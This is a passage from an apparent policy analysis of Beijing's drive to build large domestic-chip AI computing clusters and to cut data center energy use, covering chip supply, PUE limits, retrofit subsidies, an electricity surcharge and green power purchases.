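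Slow links between chips can also waste much of a cluster's speed. If the chips calculate for one second in each training step and then take another half second to exchange results, they are idle for a third of the time. Buying faster chips would not shorten the exchange. In an interview, Dong Longfei, a senior vice president at the chip maker Moore Threads, compared 256 chips to an orchestra of 256 musicians, who may all play well alone but still have to play together (杨, 2026, *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*).

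Breakdowns become a serious problem at this scale. If each chip fails once every five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 chips will have a failure about every 4.4 hours, and a cluster of 100,000 about every 26 minutes. A single failure can stop the whole training run, and the operators then have to restart it from the last saved copy. A chip that is reliable enough to answer users' questions, where another machine can take over, may therefore be too unreliable for a training run that lasts months.

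The other obstacle is chip supply. 北电数智 (2024), a state-owned Beijing company that runs a large AI computing center, wrote that China did not have enough capacity to make advanced chips. Tencent's capital spending rose only 3% in 2025, less than planned, and its president blamed the supply of GPUs, according to the China Securities Journal. Shortages continued in 2026. Dong said in July that demand for computing exceeded supply, and James warned that limited chip production could delay the national network.

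Subsidies do little to relieve a chip shortage in the short run. If factories are already selling all the chips they can make, a grant to a buyer in Beijing mainly helps that buyer outbid someone elsewhere. Over several years, reliable demand could lead manufacturers to expand, but they would still need the equipment to do so.

### Beijing's projects

The Beijing Digital Economy Computing Power Center, in Jiuxianqiao, Chaoyang district, combines chips from different makers. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Construction of Beijing Digital Economy Computing Power Center Completed* (2025) describes it as an exaflop-scale center and reports that construction finished in early 2025. The center's operator, 北电数智, planned a cluster of 10,000 chips and proposed managing Chinese and foreign chips on one neutral platform. The foreign chips help fill the gap in supply while the company tests Chinese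 chips on a wide range of real tasks and adapts software to them.

This is a sensible way to introduce new chips because customers can move one task at a time and keep the rest on hardware they know, while the chip makers learn what goes wrong. But a center with foreign chips can't show that a 100% self-controllable center works, so the city needs the all-domestic demonstration centers that the plan also calls for.

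Other projects are meant to improve the links between chips. A "super-node" connects hundreds or thousands of chips so tightly that they work much like one computer. In September 2025, more than 30 companies, including China Mobile and the server maker IEIT Systems, backed a Beijing consortium to develop super-nodes and use them in fields such as health care and manufacturing (Li Jing, 2025, *Beijing sets out plan to lead China's AI drive*). The consortium, which three municipal bodies endorsed, brings hardware suppliers together with model developers and builds on a 2024 group that had worked on connecting clusters.

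The hardware has since advanced quickly. At a Shanghai trade fair in July 2026, Huawei exhibited a super-node of 1,024 Ascend 950 chips, which together are rated at 1 EFLOPS at 8-bit precision, according to 杨. Sugon presented an all-Chinese cluster design for 100,000 chips. These manufacturers' ratings and exhibits suggest that Chinese companies can build large systems, but they are weaker evidence that the systems can complete a long training run.

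To address the software problem, Beijing is backing FlagOS, an open-source project led by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Developers write an operation once, and a compiler translates it into instructions for each supported chip. A shared communication library moves data between chips, including chips from different makers. FlagOS could save developers from rewriting their programs for every supplier. But general-purpose code often runs more slowly than code tuned for one chip, and someone still has to maintain the translation for each new chip model.

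The city's digital economy plan for 2026 to 2030 continues this work by supporting FlagOS and AI extensions to RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions a processor follows. It also calls for faster construction of a platform to test successive versions of domestic chips. The 2024 plan had already promised a chip-testing platform, and if this is the same one, it was still unfinished in September 2026.

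In January 2026 Yang Xiuling, director of Beijing's development and reform commission, announced that the city aims to build a much larger facility, a domestically produced cluster with more than 100,000 chips (China Daily, 2026). With chips as fast as those in Huawei's super-node, it would provide about 100 EFLOPS at 8-bit precision. If developers used it to train a leading model, it would test the 2027 goal much more convincingly than a small demonstration center.

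### Results up to late 2026

There is some evidence that domestic hardware is in use in the city. For example, China Mobile installed a Huawei system of about 1,000 chips in Changping in September 2026. But one installation is a poor guide to the overall share of domestic chips. None of the twelve main indicators in the digital economy plan for 2026 to 2030 measures their use. Unless the city publishes a separate count, outsiders will not be able to check whether it met the stricter reading of the goal, even after 2027.

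Domestic chips have a mixed record in training AI models. In January 2026 the Beijing developer Zhipu announced that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Huawei chips. This shows a complete training run is possible, although image generators usually take much less computing to train than the largest language models.

DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, had less success. It delayed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, according to a 2025 Financial Times report that Zhong summarizes. DeepSeek is known for getting the most out of hardware, so its failure is strong evidence that the chips or their software were not ready for work at that level. It is weaker evidence about the Ascend 950, which came later.

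### Chinese and US rules on foreign chips

In November 2025, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese regulators had told new data centers with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete were reportedly told to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. The Digital Economy Computing Power Center was already finished, but under this guidance a new state-funded center could not use the same mix of chips.

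Beijing has added a similar condition to its computing vouchers. In its 2026 guide, the bureau refuses support for computing equipment that national authorities have declared a security risk or advised against using. The 2025 guide has no such exclusion. The bureau does not name any chips, so the effect depends on what the national authorities have said about each product.

The loss could be large for research institutes, which can claim up to half of their rental bill, with a cap of 30 million yuan. For bills within that limit, a provider with excluded chips might have to charge half as much as its competitors to offer an equally good deal. Software and manufacturing companies get 20% at most, so they have less reason to switch.

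Chinese developers could use Nvidia chips without importing them by renting capacity in overseas data centers, but the United States has restricted this too. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Moonshot, a leading Beijing developer, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

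If developers bring this work back to China, they will compete for the same scarce domestic chips. Moonshot's position also shows a weakness in counting only the chips inside Beijing, because every center in the city could run on Chinese hardware while the city's best developers still trained their models on Nvidia chips abroad. The plan's softer commitment is to strive for enough self-controllable computing to train large models by 2027, which comes closer to measuring dependence on foreign chips.

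## Cutting data center energy use and buying green power

Beijing's existing data centers had an average PUE of 1.40 in 2025, according to the city's digital economy plan for 2026 to 2030. The 2024 plan requires all of them to reach 1.35 by the end of 2027, a target that now looks doubtful. Since 2026 the city's policy has been to charge inefficient centers extra for electricity. The charge is large enough to matter to the least efficient centers, but a center just above the limit could pay it instead of improving.

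### The three limits

The plan limits power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data center's total energy use to that of its computing equipment, to 1.35 for existing data centers and generally to 1.25 for new and expanded AI centers. The limit for new and expanded AI centers is 1.15 if they are large, advanced and use more than 30,000 tonnes of coal equivalent a year. Chinese statisticians convert electricity to coal in two ways, and the plan doesn't specify which it uses. The first counts 1 kWh as 0.1229 kg of coal, based on heat content, which puts the threshold at about 244 million kWh. The second counts 1 kWh as about 0.3 kg, based on the coal a power station burns, which puts it at about 100 million kWh. A 10 EFLOPS cluster of Nvidia A100 chips running at full power would use about 260 million kWh a year and exceed both thresholds. A cluster half that size would exceed only the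 second.

*数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划* (2024), the national action plan for greener data centers, also sets a PUE limit of 1.25 for large new centers by the end of 2025, but its limit for projects in the national computing hubs is 1.2. Beijing is part of the Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei hub. If the hub limit covers sites in the city, a new center with a PUE of 1.23 would meet Beijing's plan but violate the national one.

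### How operators lower PUE

Cooling is the main target for energy savings. Computing equipment uses 45–60% of a data center's electricity, cooling 30–40% and power distribution 5–10%, according to the Economic Daily's *数据中心建设强化“算电协同”* (2026). Those shares imply a PUE of about 1.7 to 2.2, so they describe older centers. At a PUE of 1.35, computing equipment uses 74% of the electricity. To lower its PUE to 1.35, a center has to cut its non-computing electricity use by 30% if it starts at 1.5, and by 56% if it starts at 1.8.

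The simplest step is to keep the hot air leaving the servers away from the cold air going in. Operators can also cool with outside air, which works well in Beijing's winters, or by evaporating water. Evaporation saves electricity but uses water, which is scarce in Beijing, and PUE does not measure water use.

Air cooling becomes inadequate as AI chips get denser. A traditional rack of servers draws a few kilowatts, while an AI rack can draw tens of kilowatts or more than 100. Liquid carries heat away much better than air. Some systems pump it through metal plates attached to the chips, and others immerse the electronics in a fluid that boils as it absorbs heat. The Economic Daily cites a PUE as low as 1.04 for an immersion system in Hefei. Meeting the limit of 1.15 is therefore technically possible, and the Beijing Digital Economy Computing Power Center has reported a PUE of 1.146.

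Equipment also loses some electricity as heat each time it changes the voltage or converts between alternating and direct current. More efficient transformers and direct-current supply reduce these losses. Modular power supplies let an operator switch off spare units and run the rest closer to full load, where they waste less. Filling empty racks also helps, because a half-empty center still has to run much of its cooling and power equipment.

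### What PUE leaves out

A center can lower its electricity use and still have a worse PUE. Suppose its servers use 10 million kWh a year and overhead, meaning everything else, uses 3.5 million, for a PUE of 1.35. The operator buys more efficient servers that do the same work with 8 million kWh, and the overhead falls to 3.2 million. Total use drops by 17%, but the PUE rises to 1.40, which puts the center over the limit.

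PUE also doesn't measure how efficient the chips are. If a center replaced its Nvidia chips with less efficient domestic ones, it would need more electricity for the same work, but its PUE might not change. The national action plan deals with this separately by requiring new data centers to buy servers that meet an energy-saving standard.

The city's digital economy plan now also aims to raise the number of tokens generated per kWh from 5 million in 2025 to 20 million in 2030. Cutting average PUE from 1.40 to 1.35 would raise that number by less than 4%, so nearly all of the fourfold gain has to come from better chips, software and models. A weakness of this measure is that it could improve just because users switched to smaller models, which need much less electricity per token than large ones.

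### Retrofit, convert or leave

The bureau's November 2024 scheme for existing data centers encourages those with a power usage effectiveness (PUE) above 1.35 to retrofit. The city pays up to 1,200 yuan (about $170) per tonne of coal equivalent saved through energy-saving technology, and up to 30% of the eligible investment in other green projects, such as saving water or installing solar panels. A single project can receive at most 30 million yuan.

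Paying for verified savings is better value for the city than paying the share of investment promised in the plan, because an expensive cooling system that saves little energy would receive little money. But neither the scheme nor the plan specifies how to convert electricity savings into tonnes of coal. A yearly saving of 1 million kWh would earn up to about 147,000 yuan if converted by the heat content of the electricity, or 360,000 yuan if converted by the coal a power station burns to generate it. The cap on payments hardly matters for these projects, since an operator would have to save 25,000 tonnes of coal to reach it.

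The second choice is to convert the site into an AI center. Under the plan, conversion must not increase total energy use, so the operator has to free up electricity for AI chips by cutting waste. A center that uses 20 million kWh a year at a PUE of 1.8 delivers 11.1 million kWh to its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.25, it would deliver 16 million, enough to run about 2,250 A100s at full power all year. Those chips would provide 0.7 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision, so matching one 10 EFLOPS cluster would take 14 such conversions. Converting ordinary data centers one at a time could therefore recreate the small, scattered AI sites that the plan was meant to end. The scheme supports only larger conversions, which avoids some of this problem.

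An operator cannot claim both retrofit and conversion support for the same data center. A conversion usually includes new cooling and power equipment, so the city could otherwise pay twice for the same work. The rule probably favors retrofits, because the scheme sets a formula for retrofit rewards but offers only "certain support" to selected conversion projects.

If a center can neither complete a retrofit nor convert, the plan says officials should guide it to move out or close. The 2024 scheme has no such step, though it encourages large, efficient centers to take over the work of inefficient ones. The Beijing Municipal Government's previous program, for 2021 to 2023, targeted much less efficient centers. It called for closing storage centers with a PUE above 2.0 and retrofitting centers above 1.8. Many operators whose centers met those thresholds are now over the limit.

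### The electricity surcharge

The city already had rules for charging higher electricity prices to users that exceed energy limits. Under the 2024 scheme, officials apply these to data centers from 2026, based on each center's actual PUE in the previous year. The surcharge covers only part of the electricity:

charged electricity = (actual PUE − 1.35) ÷ actual PUE × total use

The charge applies to the electricity that a center would save by reaching a PUE of 1.35 with the same computing load. The rate is 0.2 yuan per kWh for a PUE up to 1.7 and 0.5 yuan above that. A center that uses 20 million kWh a year at a PUE of 1.5 would need only 18 million at 1.35, so it pays for 2 million kWh, or 400,000 yuan.

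The table shows the yearly cost for centers that use 20 million kWh. The last column values the wasted electricity at 0.65 yuan per kWh, the top of the 0.61–0.65 yuan range for large users in State Grid's February 2026 price table for Shaanxi province. Beijing's prices differ, so these costs are only a rough guide.

| PUE | Charged electricity (kWh) | Surcharge (yuan) | Value of electricity saved at 1.35 (yuan) |
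|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 0.7 million | 143,000 | 464,000 |
| 1.50 | 2.0 million | 400,000 | 1.3 million |
| 1.70 | 4.1 million | 824,000 | 2.7 million |
| 1.80 | 5.0 million | 2.5 million | 3.25 million |

The higher rate applies to all of the charged electricity, so the bill jumps from 824,000 yuan at a PUE of 1.70 to more than 2 million yuan just above it. That gives an operator at 1.75 a strong reason to improve slightly, but not necessarily to reach 1.35.

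An operator that wants its money back in five years could spend up to about 30 million yuan on a full retrofit at a PUE of 1.8, counting the saved electricity, the avoided surcharge and the city's reward. Without the surcharge, the limit would be about 17–18 million. At a PUE of 1.5, it would be about 9 million yuan, including 2 million from the avoided surcharge.

The surcharge is probably enough to change decisions at 1.8, where it nearly doubles the yearly return on a retrofit. At 1.5, most of the return comes from a lower electricity bill, which the operator could have had years ago. If the operator didn't retrofit for that saving, it may not do so for another 400,000 yuan a year. Some operators pass electricity costs on to their tenants, and many are reluctant to rebuild the cooling around servers that have to keep running.

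The surcharge may also shrink. In June 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission and other departments allowed regions to merge their punitive electricity prices into one, with a maximum surcharge of 0.1 yuan per kWh, according to GMT8 Press' *Regions can merge and integrate existing differential electricity prices* (2026). It is unclear whether this covers data centers. If it does, and Beijing still charges only for the excess electricity, the bill at a PUE of 1.8 would fall from 2.5 million yuan to 500,000 yuan.

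No public record appears to exist of any data center paying the surcharge in 2026. The scheme also calls for publishing the names of centers at or below 1.35. A center that completes a retrofit can apply to end the surcharge after three months of stable operation within the limit.

### Buying green power

The 2024 scheme sets higher green power targets for less efficient centers. By 2025, centers with a PUE up to 1.2 were to aim for a 20% share, those up to 1.35 for 30%, and those above 1.35 for 40%. Meeting these targets would roughly even out their use of other power. For each kWh that reaches the computing equipment, centers at 1.2 and 1.6 would both use 0.96 kWh of non-green electricity, and one at 1.35 would use about 0.95. The scheme sets no penalty for missing the targets.

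A data center can buy green power directly from generating companies or through a retailer, or it can buy green certificates separately from its electricity. Under *北京市2026年电力市场化交易方案*, the city's draft electricity trading rules for 2026, business users should in principle buy their power on the market. The rules encourage those using more than 5 million kWh a year to deal with generators directly, and the bureau's scheme for existing data centers has the same threshold. A retail contract for green power lists separate prices for the electricity and its environmental value.

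A data center that contracts to buy solar power still runs on electricity from whichever power stations are supplying the grid at the time, including at night. In Ningxia, by contrast, a China Mobile data center began receiving electricity directly from a 500-megawatt solar farm in May 2026, and green power now covers over 80% of its use, according to Xinhua's *China leverages green power to fuel computing boom* (2026). A wind farm under construction nearby is meant to help supply the center at night. Few sites in Beijing have room for anything similar, which is one more reason to build data centers in the regions to the west.

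Beijing has plenty of green power to buy. Users in the city traded 18.8 billion kWh of it from January to April 2026, 83% more than a year earlier and 64% of all market trading (GMT8 Press, *Beijing's green electricity market transaction scale surpasses thermal power*, 2026). Almost all of it came from other provinces. At that rate, a 10 EFLOPS cluster of A100s would use less than 0.5% of the supply. Meeting the city's 2027 capacity goal of 200 EFLOPS with equally efficient chips would use less than 10%.

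These figures cover every kind of user, so they don't show whether data centers met their 2025 shares. The city has since raised its requirements for new centers. The 2024 plan called for some showcase centers to run on 100% green power, while the digital economy plan requires it of all new AI centers. Yicai's *北京：新建算力中心100%使用绿电* (2026) reports that the city's energy plan, issued in October 2026, extends the requirement to new computing centers in general. For comparison, in its industrial plan for 2026 to 2030, the city expects green power to supply 80% of the growth in electricity used for production.

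### Results and the 2030 goal

Beijing's 2025 average of 1.40 is only slightly better than the national average, which had fallen to 1.42 by June of that year, according to the China Securities Journal. That was already well within the national goal of 1.5 for the end of 2025. The Economic Daily reports that new data centers in the national hubs are now generally between 1.2 and 1.3, so Beijing's limit of 1.25 for new AI centers is not unusually strict.

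The bureau planned to advance green retrofits at 40 existing data centers in 2026, according to China Daily. The city has not said how many data centers have a power usage effectiveness (PUE) above 1.35, so 40 could be most of them or a small part. The timing is also tight, because a center that finishes its retrofit in late 2027 could still have an annual PUE above the limit.

The 2024 plan's goal for 2027 is a limit for each center. The digital economy plan's binding goal of less than 1.35 by 2030 is presumably an average, because the plan's single figure of 1.40 for 2025 must be one. The later goal therefore does not formally postpone the earlier one. Four equally large centers, three at 1.2 and one at 1.7, would meet the 2030 goal with an average of 1.325, although the fourth would be far over the 2024 plan's limit.

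The new goal suggests that officials do not expect to meet the old one. If every center were at or below 1.35 by the end of 2027, the average would almost certainly be below 1.35 three years before the new deadline. Officials may have chosen a cautious date because the new goal is binding, but they would have little need for so much caution if they were confident of meeting the 2027 goal.

Beijing could also reach the 2030 average without retrofitting any data centers. Those that open in the next few years will count as existing centers by 2030, unless the city freezes the list of existing centers before then. If new centers with a PUE of 1.25 used just over a third of all computing electricity and the older ones stayed at 1.40, the average would fall below 1.35.
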